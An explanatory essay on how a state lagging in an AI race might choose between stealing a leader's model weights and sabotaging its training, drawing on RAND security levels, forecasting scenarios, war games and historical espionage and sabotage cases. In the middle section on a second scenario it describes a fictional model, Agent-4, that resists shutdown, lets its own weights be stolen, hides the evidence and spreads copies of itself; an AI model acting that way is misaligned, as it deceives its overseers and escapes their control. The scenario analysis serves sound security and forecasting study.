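# Stealing a rival's AI model weights or sabotaging its training: how a lagging state would choose

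## What does it mean to steal a rival's model weights or to sabotage its training?

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence as a source of military and economic power, and only a few countries have companies that can build the strongest systems. The leader is the state whose AI projects are ahead, and a lagging state is a rival whose projects are behind or absent. Most writing on the subject treats the United States as the leader and China as the lagging state. A lagging state can try to catch up through its own work, but it can also act against the leader directly. The two acts that strategists discuss most are stealing the leader's best model and sabotaging the leader's work on the next one.

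### Weights and training runs

A large AI model is a network of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that determine what each calculation does. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A long computation called a training run produces these numbers. The software starts from more or less arbitrary values, has the network predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over roughly an internet's worth of text. Later rounds train the model to follow instructions and to carry out tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result.

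All this takes months on thousands of specialised chips, whose combined computing power people in the field call compute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Training compute for the leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

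Training produces a file of weights. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3's file takes up 1.56 terabytes. That is about half a byte per weight, and a connection of ten gigabits a second can move the file in about twenty minutes. Moonshot released the file for free, so anyone with the hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell only the models' answers.

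Finding the weights is the expensive part, and a copy works as well as the original. According to RAND, a thief then needs only the compute to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network. In 2024 the compute cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The half-cent figure somewhat understates the difficulty for a state that wants hundreds of thousands of copies doing research at once, because that takes a great many chips, which the state may not have.

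"Finished" is also an imprecise word for a model, because developers keep updating models after the main training run. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) expected daily updates by 2027 in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a race between the United States and China. A stolen file doesn't include later updates, so it starts to go out of date on the day of the theft.

### Four ways to act against a leader

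Stealing a model's weights means copying them without permission. The owner's copy still works, customers notice nothing, and the owner's researchers can keep improving the model. But the owner is no longer the only one with that model, and the thief can run it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring and retrain it for other purposes.

Algorithmic secrets are the methods and know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who call them algorithmic insights, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who learned of it before publication would have had no model to run, but the spy's employers could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. Such know-how is valuable because better methods greatly reduce the compute that training requires. Between 2012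 and 2023, they halved the compute a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply the know-how would gain little from using it, but might sell it to someone else.

Secrets are also much harder to protect than weights, because they sit in code, documents and people's heads. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated that a damaging leak of secrets might be one kilobyte a month, compared with two terabytes for weights. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but the ratio of those figures is two billion. The victim keeps its know-how and may never learn that someone else has it too. Theft of secrets overlaps with theft of weights, since a copied model can reveal some of the methods that produced it.

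Distillation is training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it through the same public interface that customers use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and says they have collected billions of tokens (word fragments) since late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and the agencies believe it makes that development significantly faster and cheaper.

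Both accounts come from the injured side, and the agencies claim at most that the Chinese government probably knew. RAND's 2024 report counted distillation among the ways to steal weights, but the copier never obtains the weights. It gets a model that imitates some of what the original can do. The victim keeps its model, its secrets and in some cases the subscription fees, but loses part of its commercial advantage.

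Sabotage is any deliberate act that slows, corrupts or destroys the leader's AI development, and it is easiest to sort by what it affects. Damage to data and code leaves the leader with a model that is worse than it should be or that it can no longer trust, and the leader may lose more time searching for the cause than it loses to the fault itself. Dean expects a well-hidden fault to hold a project back for weeks or months. Interfering with a data centre's operations leaves the chips intact but idle or unreliable, so the leader mostly loses time. Damage to buildings or power supply removes capacity until somebody rebuilds it, and is the hardest of the three to pass off as an accident. All three reduce or delay what the leader has without improving the saboteur's own AI.

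### The research multiplier

The argument that delaying a rival by only a few months would matter depends on the use of AI to do AI research.

*AI 2027* measures this with a research multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week's work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so a tool that doubles the speed of writing code does not give a multiplier of 2. It applies only to improvements in methods. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to methods and half to additional compute, so it translates a multiplier of 10 into overall progress about five times as fast.

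A lead in AI can compound, because a strong model speeds up the research that produces the next one. In an ordinary industry, a product does little to help design its successor, so a firm that is two months ahead is ahead by two months' work. By August 2027 in the scenario, the Chinese project is two months behind and does research at 10 times the old human pace, while the American project does it at 25 times that pace. Two months at the American speed amount to 50 months of research at the old pace. If both projects held those speeds for another month, the gap would widen by another 15 months of research at the old pace.

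These numbers come from a fictional scenario, and its notes give a reason for caution. The multiplier describes relative speed, and research has diminishing returns. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, a project with a multiplier of 100 would hit them in about three to five weeks. It would then slow down, and a laggard could close much of the gap. A short lead is therefore worth most if the leader can use it decisively before the rival catches up. Officials in the scenario fear that a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack.

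The multiplier can also be used to measure sabotage. The slowdown rate is the share of the victim's research speed that sabotage removes. In Dean's example, the multiplier would have reached 27.8 without sabotage but reaches only 25, a slowdown rate of a tenth.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a company must protect its weights depends on who is trying to take them. Most of this literature uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report defines five classes of attacker by the resources behind a single operation, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each named for the class it should stop.

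| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
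| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate the resources of the top two classes because they exclude the infrastructure and access that a state has already built up, over decades in the case of the fifth class. RAND also sets a weaker standard for SL5 than for SL4, since an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, while an SL5 system need only be one that could plausibly be claimed to do so.

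The last two rows can describe the same state. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 operations a year of the fourth class, but only a handful of the fifth. Which class a company faces depends on how badly the state wants what the company has. A lagging state that believes the AI race will settle its future has strong reason to use one of its few fifth-class operations on the leader's weights.

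A company can protect different assets at different levels. In 2025, Dean split the scale into one rating for weights and another for secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did much the same in 2026, adding protections for know-how to those for weights. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

Neither RAND report rates protection against sabotage. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data) from integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the system runs when its owner needs it). Theft breaches confidentiality, while sabotage breaches integrity or availability. RAND's 2024 report explicitly excluded integrity and availability, and its successor covers them only where they affect confidentiality. Some defences against theft will also help against sabotage, since both may require access to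 the network. But a developer that reached SL5 for its weights could still depend on a power line that is exposed to attack.

### Three aims

A lagging state may want to match the leader, slow it down, or block one particular system. These goals require different acts, and a state can achieve one while failing at the others.

Parity means having AI about as good as the leader's. Theft can produce it directly, at least for a time. Whether parity lasts depends on the thief's catch-up capacity, which is its ability to use its own compute, engineers and know-how to turn a stolen model into lasting progress. A state with little catch-up capacity gets one good model, which then goes out of date. Sabotage can produce parity only by holding the leader back, and only if the saboteur's own project keeps advancing in the meantime.

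A state may want only delay, to give itself time to finish its own model, build chip factories, negotiate, or harden its defences against whatever the leader is making. Theft doesn't directly provide that time, because the leader's work goes on as before. A discovered theft may even speed the leader up by frightening its government into spending more. A state that would be content with either a better model or a slower rival can compare the two options using the break-even slowdown, the slowdown rate at which sabotage narrows the gap as much as a successful theft would. Suppose the leader works at a multiplier of 10, so that in six months it does 60 months' worth of ordinary research. Slowing it by a tenth would remove six months' worth of that research. Theft would narrow the gap more if the stolen model brought the thief more than six months' worth closer over the same period.

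Prevention, the third aim, is the most demanding. The state wants to stop the leader from ever using a system it considers intolerable, such as an AI that could disable the state's nuclear deterrent. Stealing a copy of an earlier model does not achieve this, and neither does a single act of sabotage if the leader can repair the damage and start again. The state must therefore be able to repeat the sabotage or credibly threaten to. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, concerns this aim. A three-month delay might satisfy a state that only wanted time but may be a failure for one that wants prevention.

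## What do lagging states do in the scenarios and war games?

Forecasters have tried to work out how a lagging state would behave near the end of an AI race by writing detailed scenarios and running war games, in which people play the governments and companies involved. In these, the lagging state regularly steals from the leader. Sabotage is also common, but it tends to come later, and the leader uses it too.

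### One theft and a failed reprisal

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time without a particular ending in mind, then scrapped the draft and started over the same way. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (war games that players talk through around a table) and on comments from more than 100 people. The theft of model weights happens before the story splits into two endings, so it is part of both.

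In mid-2026 the fictional China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain. The government makes its AI companies share their data and methods, and starts concentrating chips at one heavily guarded site beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies have been stealing OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets all along. The intelligence services now plan to steal the weights too, and think they may get only one chance. Other officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, which makes most of the chips that American AI companies use, but China chooses to steal the weights instead.

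In AI 2027, the lagging state acts in February 2027. OpenBrain has just shown officials in Washington a new model, Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability, because Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers and thousands of copies can work at once. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, had come to expect this order of events. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which gives his own opinions, lists hacking among the first AI skills that will matter in geopolitics.

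The Chinese leadership recognises how important Agent-2 is and orders its theft, which succeeds. But OpenBrain notices the unusual flow of data, and the theft is clearly the work of a state. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails, because it started late and hadn't committed the resources to get its people into the right places. Russian spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has little use for them because it has no notable AI project of its own.

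The American president responds by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By now 40% of China's AI compute is at the guarded site, which has no outside network connections and keeps its teams separate. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get its stolen model running.

By August China is two months behind and expects the gap to grow because the United States has tightened its chip export controls. The United States has also used wiretaps to catch the last Chinese spy inside OpenBrain. Doves in the Chinese leadership suggest trying harder to steal the weights again. Hawks want action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. Theft is thus a more moderate option in this story than acting against Taiwan to slow the leader. China would also welcome an arms control treaty,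 but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement. By the story's fork in October, China has neither stolen a second model nor moved against Taiwan.

The United States, which is ahead, is the country that turns to disruption. Besides the failed cyberattacks, the White House asks the Pentagon in August for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. In October OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and they want to stop using it. If OpenBrain paused, the United States would lose its lead unless it could sabotage the Chinese project, which would probably take physical strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Because OpenBrain is ahead, copying DeepCent's models would not help it much, but slowing DeepCent down would give OpenBrain time to check its own models.

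The story mentions Chinese disruption only in passing. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn American opinion against AI, which is at most a mild form of sabotage. Dean's security supplement is more explicit, with both governments attempting sabotage. They start in 2026 with minor efforts to corrupt training data and move to aggressive cyberattacks after the theft, with the American attacks consistently doing more damage. Each side tries to stay hidden at first but later cares less, because relations are already so bad. China therefore uses both theft and sabotage in the scenario, but the theft matters more to the plot.

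### Why the story has only one theft

AI 2027 nearly included a second theft. It describes China also getting Agent-3 or Agent-4 as very plausible, and the choice of whether to include this as a toss-up. The scenario leaves the second theft out for two reasons. OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder, especially by making it take much longer to prepare. China was also only two to three months behind by then, so it would gain less from a second stolen model than it had from the first.

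The small gap is a puzzling reason to hold back from theft. By August a two-month lead is worth years of ordinary research, and the Chinese leaders in the story believe that small differences in AI now will mean critical military gaps later. The argument works better when the two reasons are combined. If a theft takes months to prepare and the leader brings out a much better model every few months, the stolen copy may well be out of date by the time the thief gets it.

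Others expected China to steal more often. Greenblatt, a member of the technical staff at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who commented on the scenario before its release, guessed that China would have obtained at least the results of the later training rounds of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights. OpenBrain's main protection in the story is a limit on how much data can leave its data centres, which works because the weights file is so big. Greenblatt had become less confident in such limits because developers were moving towards smaller models with more of this later training, and because a thief might be able to compress a model further than he had assumed. He also thought the security forecast had neglected distillation, which would make a moderate difference. He still considered a single theft plausible, but less likely.

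The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenBrain has only three main models before December 2027, when its security becomes really good, so two thefts would already take two of the three. Banerjee, writing about states stealing models, thought attackers might have only "one chance" but wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard.

The authors were less sure about sabotage than about theft. They assumed that the two sides' sabotage efforts would roughly cancel out, which is slightly odd given how much more damage Dean expects from the American attacks. They also described the subject as under-explored. If attackers turned out to have the advantage, they thought, the theft-centered story could change a good deal, with sabotage slowing both projects much as the MAIM thesis predicts.

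### What the later dates change

The *AI 2027* team never regarded 2027 as a firm date. It was their most likely single year when they published, but their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought AI of this kind was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast peaks in the near future and has a long tail after it. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with forecasts that peaked around the end of 2027 and had a median of 2031. As far as its author knew, nobody associated with the scenario expected events to go as fast as it depicts.

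In July 2025 the authors moved the median date for a "superhuman coder" back by a year and a half, but kept 2027 as a serious possibility. A superhuman coder is an AI that does any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and cheaper. A note from December 2025 gives 2030 as Lifland's median for the same milestone at the time of publication.

A lagging state might act differently if the race were slower, though not necessarily if the same events happened later. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything within a single year, but its authors thought this could plausibly take up to five times as long. Five years would leave room for many more operations that each take months to prepare, but would also give the leader time to protect itself, so a slower race doesn't clearly favour the thief. Dean estimates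 that an all-out government effort could raise the security of the weights from level 3 to level 5 in about twelve months.

### A second story with more sabotage

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the timeline of the organisation's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, but changes two premises. Three American companies are within a month of each other, whereas *AI 2027* had one dominant company. The second change is that Agent-4, the model secretly working against its makers, resists when they try to shut it down.

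China again begins more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2 in early 2027, without much subtlety. It keeps trying, and in October it steals Agent-4 too, with help it doesn't know about. Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work and expects OpenBrain to shut it down, lets the theft succeed. It then hides the evidence, so nobody in the United States finds out.

By early November China is ahead for the first time. The theft alone would at best have let it draw level, but the American government has meanwhile concluded that Agent-4 is probably dangerous and has ordered OpenBrain to stop running it.

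Sabotage comes next, mostly from countries that were never close to the lead. Agent-4 spreads its own weights across the internet, and more than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, cautiously begin using it. They are in some ways in the position of a successful thief, with one of the best models in the world, but they know that the United States has far more compute and will leave them behind anyway. Some use Agent-4 to launch cyberattacks on American AI projects, and the United States responds with cyberattacks of its own.

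In one scenario, an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates on 4 December. Iran calls this self-defence and promises more attacks until the United States halts its AI development. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and by the end of the year the main powers have signed a treaty to pause AI research.

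A state may turn to both theft and sabotage, as in this story, because having the model doesn't remove the motive for sabotage if the state lacks the chips to keep up afterwards. But the story is poor evidence about what governments would do on their own, because Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart have been stirring up hostility and advising leaders throughout. The Americans' own AI warns them to take the threats seriously because the AIs behind the threats don't fear retaliation as people do.

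Kokotajlo commented that the story, with so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty, was a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. But he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the exercises his organisation runs.

The second story also isn't independent support for the claim that lagging states usually steal. It takes its first theft, China's theft of Agent-2, from *AI 2027*, along with the timeline and most of the characters. Both stories include that theft because one group of forecasters expected it in 2025.

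### What players do when they are behind

In war games, at least, different people make the decision each time. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. It may keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the results using dice and each team's scores for budget, soft power, military power and cyber power. The last step on the chart is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

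Most games had 8 to 12 players, and the groups ranged from AI companies and think tanks to university courses. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Governments did most of the spying, though companies did it too, and they used bribery as well as hacking. Late in the game, one side surprisingly often led in AI while the other led in cyber power. The side with more cyber power could then steal the leader's work and reverse the standings in the final turn, so players who had spent the whole game building up their research sometimes ended up helping their opponents.

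Players in these games sabotaged research from early on, though their cyber operations were more often for espionage. Then, in "quite a few games", the runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner from finishing its most advanced AI. The runner-up was usually a government and its allied company, on either the American or the Chinese side. Some of these attacks were cyber operations and others used military force. In a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories, which set the Western companies back significantly and sometimes gave China more compute.

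The facilitators think players become more aggressive towards the end because a state with no treaty protecting its independence may see a rival's finished AI as a threat to its existence, and so feel justified in taking large risks to prevent it. Prevention isn't always the only aim, however. In one typical action, the Chinese government and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to the most advanced AI and launch a joint cyber operation, either to halt the work or to be in a position to copy the result if it succeeds.

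These findings are rougher than the number of games suggests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most of them with phrases such as "quite a few", so readers can't tell how often theft happened compared with sabotage. Three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged its outcomes and supplied the recollections, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Cyber power is one of four scores that every team watches, which must encourage players to use it. Most of the players were from Europe or the United States and were less comfortable playing China. Players also don't have to live with the consequences of an attack after the last turn, whereas governments would. Still, the games show that people who know the field readily think of theft, and that some of them turn to force when they think they are about to lose for good.

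A RAND exercise gives some support to that last point, though from the American side. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes games in which players advised the American government on how to respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Players who believed that AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. Players disagreed about whether AGI would give such an advantage because they meant different things by the term.

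The AI Futures Project has also run an exercise called "Optimal China". China's player was to be highly competent and to regard both American dominance through AI and a catastrophe caused by AI itself as unacceptable. The other human players behaved as they expected the real companies and governments to behave. China put its resources into closing the compute gap and was ahead of the United States on safety, but the American government and the leading company wouldn't slow down, and China had nothing to offer them. The AIs won easily. In an earlier exercise, a similarly worried United States led the negotiations and the humans won easily, because the United States could credibly go on to win the race if the talks failed.

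A state in China's position seems to have strong reason to threaten sabotage, since it has little else to bargain with. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively, although the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence and leaves little time. At one point, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan even more important, because a month's output from its factories was now a larger share of the remaining chips. An attack on data centres can therefore favour whoever controls the supply of new chips. This was a single game, and the result could easily have been different with other players.

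| Scenario or game | Who steals | Who sabotages | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | China, once; Russia tries and fails | The United States | China wants to catch up; the United States is retaliating |
| Dean's supplement | China, once | Both | AI is getting better at hacking and the race is getting closer |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | China, twice | Iran and other states; the United States in reply | States with few chips cannot keep up even with a leading model |
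| Intelligence Rising | Mostly governments, sometimes companies | Often the runner-up, late in the game | The runner-up fears what the leader's finished AI will do to it |

### Two small polls

*AI 2027* bases part of its case for theft on two polls of security specialists by Dean. The first took place on 16 November 2024 at an AI security workshop at FAR.Labs in Berkeley, California. Dean asked 30 people whether they agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) from an American company before 2030. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed, two disagreed and four were neutral.

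About ten people met online for the second poll, on 23 January 2025. Participants gave numerical estimates, such as the chance that a government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one foreign spy. Dean used the answers to set several figures in the scenario, sometimes adjusting them to fit its faster pace.

Twenty-one out of 27 is 78%, a strong majority for a forecast of this kind. But even if these had been 27 specialists picked at random, the true share among all specialists could reasonably have been anywhere from about 60% to 90%. They were instead people attending a workshop on AI security, who probably worry about theft more than their colleagues do.

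The polls are also limited evidence of how a lagging state would choose. The statement about theft didn't name a country or say that the thief would be behind in a race. None of the questions Dean published covered how likely a lagging state was to sabotage the leader. The second poll's question about sabotage concerned how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for the United States to extend its lead. A specialist who expected theft before 2030 could have expected even more sabotage, and neither poll would have recorded it.

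The motives for theft have also changed since then. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026 that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal AI. One new reason was that the best models had begun to give a practical advantage in hacking. The year before, a product from XBow had found more security flaws than any human on a leaderboard for people who report them for a reward. Another new reason was secrecy, because Anthropic had not let outsiders try its new Mythos model and China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn added that the AI companies had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws, which made them tempting targets even for a thief with no interest in the models.

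In the scenarios, China steals mainly to catch up. The motives Lohn describes would apply even to a state with no hope of catching up, because it would still want to know which of its own systems an American model could break into.

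## When have states stolen a rival's technology, and when have they sabotaged it?

Players in a war game lose nothing when an attack goes wrong, so this section looks at what governments have done when the stakes were real. The choice between theft and sabotage may plausibly depend on a state's position. On this hypothesis, a state that is behind but has good engineers steals, because it can use what it takes. A state that is ahead, or that feels threatened, sabotages whoever is catching up, because it has little to gain from copying. If this also holds for AI, the scenarios built around theft are consistent with history, and the leader is more likely than the lagging state to choose sabotage.

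### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union copied its first atomic bomb from the United States. Fewer than one in a thousand people on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first bombs, spied for Moscow. But the spies included two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, at the laboratory that designed the weapons. Both passed on the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sets off a chain reaction. Getting the design from two people reassured Soviet intelligence that it wasn't American disinformation. The spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material in total, including methods for separating uranium and plans of the plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

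The stolen implosion design helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of good uranium ore that its rivals had created on purpose. The Western Allies had set out to corner the world's high-quality ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, which an implosion bomb could use. But separating enough uranium from it for the simpler gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been slow and expensive.

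Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is probably the most thorough study of the programme in English, judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb without spies two or three years later. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, pointed out that Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything the spies sent, and considered it an open question whether the spies saved any time. But checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so some saving seems likely. Gordin also accepted that the spies removed a great deal of uncertainty, which must have mattered to project leaders who had reason to think Stalin would have them executed if the test failed.

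Even a small amount of time saved in building the Soviet bomb may have had large effects. Stalin had turned down an earlier North Korean request to support an invasion of the South because he feared that the United States would intervene. By 1950 he was willing to support one, partly because he thought the bomb would keep the Americans out.

Even with the stolen papers, the Soviet Union still had most of the work to do. The Manhattan Project had put most of its effort into producing uranium and plutonium, which no spy could deliver in useful amounts. The Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and plants, and it drafted thousands of engineers and workers to build them. Many of them learned the basics from the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the American government published five days after it bombed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union could use what it stole because it also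 had world-class physicists.

The Soviet case is a good example of a capable lagging state stealing technology, but it is weaker evidence of whether such a state prefers theft to sabotage. The Soviet Union and the United States fought Germany together until it surrendered in May 1945, and during that time Moscow had little reason to want the American project to fail. Once the United States had bombs, wrecking a plant would not have eliminated them.

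### East German industry

East Germany stole technology from the West for decades, and after the state collapsed, researchers could read its spies' files. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used records of what informants in the West sent back between 1970 and 1989. They compared the flow of information about each industrial sector with the productivity gap between East and West Germany in that sector. They measured productivity as total factor productivity, which is roughly how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

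One study found that spying significantly narrowed the productivity gaps between East and West German industries. It estimates that without spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, an East German industry half as productive as its Western counterpart would have been about 43% as productive without the stolen information. As an example, a summary by the American Economic Association shows the number of computers that East German companies produced alongside the inflow of intelligence reports.

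Two details matter for AI. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, so the number of documents stolen is a poor measure of a theft's value. The gains were also especially large in sectors already close to the West German level, which suggests that a state can do more with a stolen secret when it is only slightly behind. This fits the idea of catch-up capacity.

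The estimate may overstate the effect of spying, because East Germany may have spied most in the industries where it also invested most, and those gaps might have narrowed anyway. Comparing many sectors over twenty years reduces this problem but may not remove it. Spying could also have weakened East Germany's own research even as productivity rose. A ministry that gets technology from spies has less reason to fund laboratories, and the damage from neglecting them could take years to appear.

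Twenty years of unusually thorough spying narrowed the gap without coming close to eliminating it.

### Norwegian heavy water

In the Second World War the Allies attacked a plant at Vemork in Norway that made heavy water, a form of water containing a heavier kind of hydrogen. German scientists had chosen heavy water for their experimental reactors, and the plant was their only source. Norwegian commandos blew up the production equipment in February 1943, which stopped output for a few months. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Fuhrmann, describes three other attacks. A raid by British commandos failed in 1942. Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs in November 1943 and set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.

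The raids' effect on Germany's progress towards a bomb is harder to judge. Kurt Diebner, a leader of the German project, later blamed the loss of heavy water for its failure to build a working reactor before the end of the war. But Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to make a bomb, and even a working reactor would have been only an early step towards one. This suggests that the raids deprived Germany of months' worth of heavy water, and perhaps of a reactor, but did not prevent it from building a bomb.

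The Allies sabotaged Germany's nuclear project partly because they thought they might be behind, although they were ahead for most of the campaign. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and the people running the Manhattan Project feared that Germany had a head start. A state in an AI race could also wrongly believe that it is behind, or that it is ahead, because companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves.

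### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. One advantage of sabotage through software is that the victim can mistake it for ordinary failure, and for some time Iranian engineers seem to have blamed bad parts or their own mistakes.

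Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges. American officials put the delay to the programme at 18 months to two years. Others thought this much too high, because Iran replaced the machines quickly and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the attack may even have helped Iran in the longer run by making its engineers more careful. The disagreement is partly about how fast Iran would have expanded if its centrifuges had worked properly, which nobody can observe. A victim's rate of progress after an attack therefore does not prove whether the attack worked.

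### Who attacks nuclear programmes

Norway and Natanz both fit the hypothesis fairly well, but they are famous and may not be typical. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. In their statistical tests, three factors made such cases more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and conflicting foreign policy interests. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

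Fuhrmann's own case histories don't fit the last finding well. India planned more than once in the 1980s to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but dropped the plans partly because officials feared condemnation. The United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Perhaps such consequences matter little when leaders start planning an attack but more when they decide whether to carry it out.

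Actual attacks are much rarer than plans, especially in peacetime. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and of a Syrian one in 2007. The count predates the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and it leaves out covert operations. In one such operation in 1979, according to USC Dornsife, Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor's core while it awaited shipment in a French town, but only partly succeeded. Horschig's replication dataset for *Turning a Blind Eye* covers preventive attacks on nuclear programmes up to 2023 and shows an increasing trend, though few governments admit to such operations.

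The successful attacks had modest results. Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme somewhat, while wartime strikes often missed or hit the wrong places. The successful strikes came well before the target was close to building a bomb. It also helped that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so a single raid could do most of the damage. In 1991, by contrast, American bombers missed several Iraqi facilities because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

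Experts still dispute what Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor achieved. Fuhrmann and Kreps count France's later refusal to help Iraq's programme as a benefit. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the raid led Iraq to pursue a bomb in secret and with more determination, and gave outsiders a false sense of security. Both could be right if the raid delayed one route to a bomb and made Iraq try harder on another.

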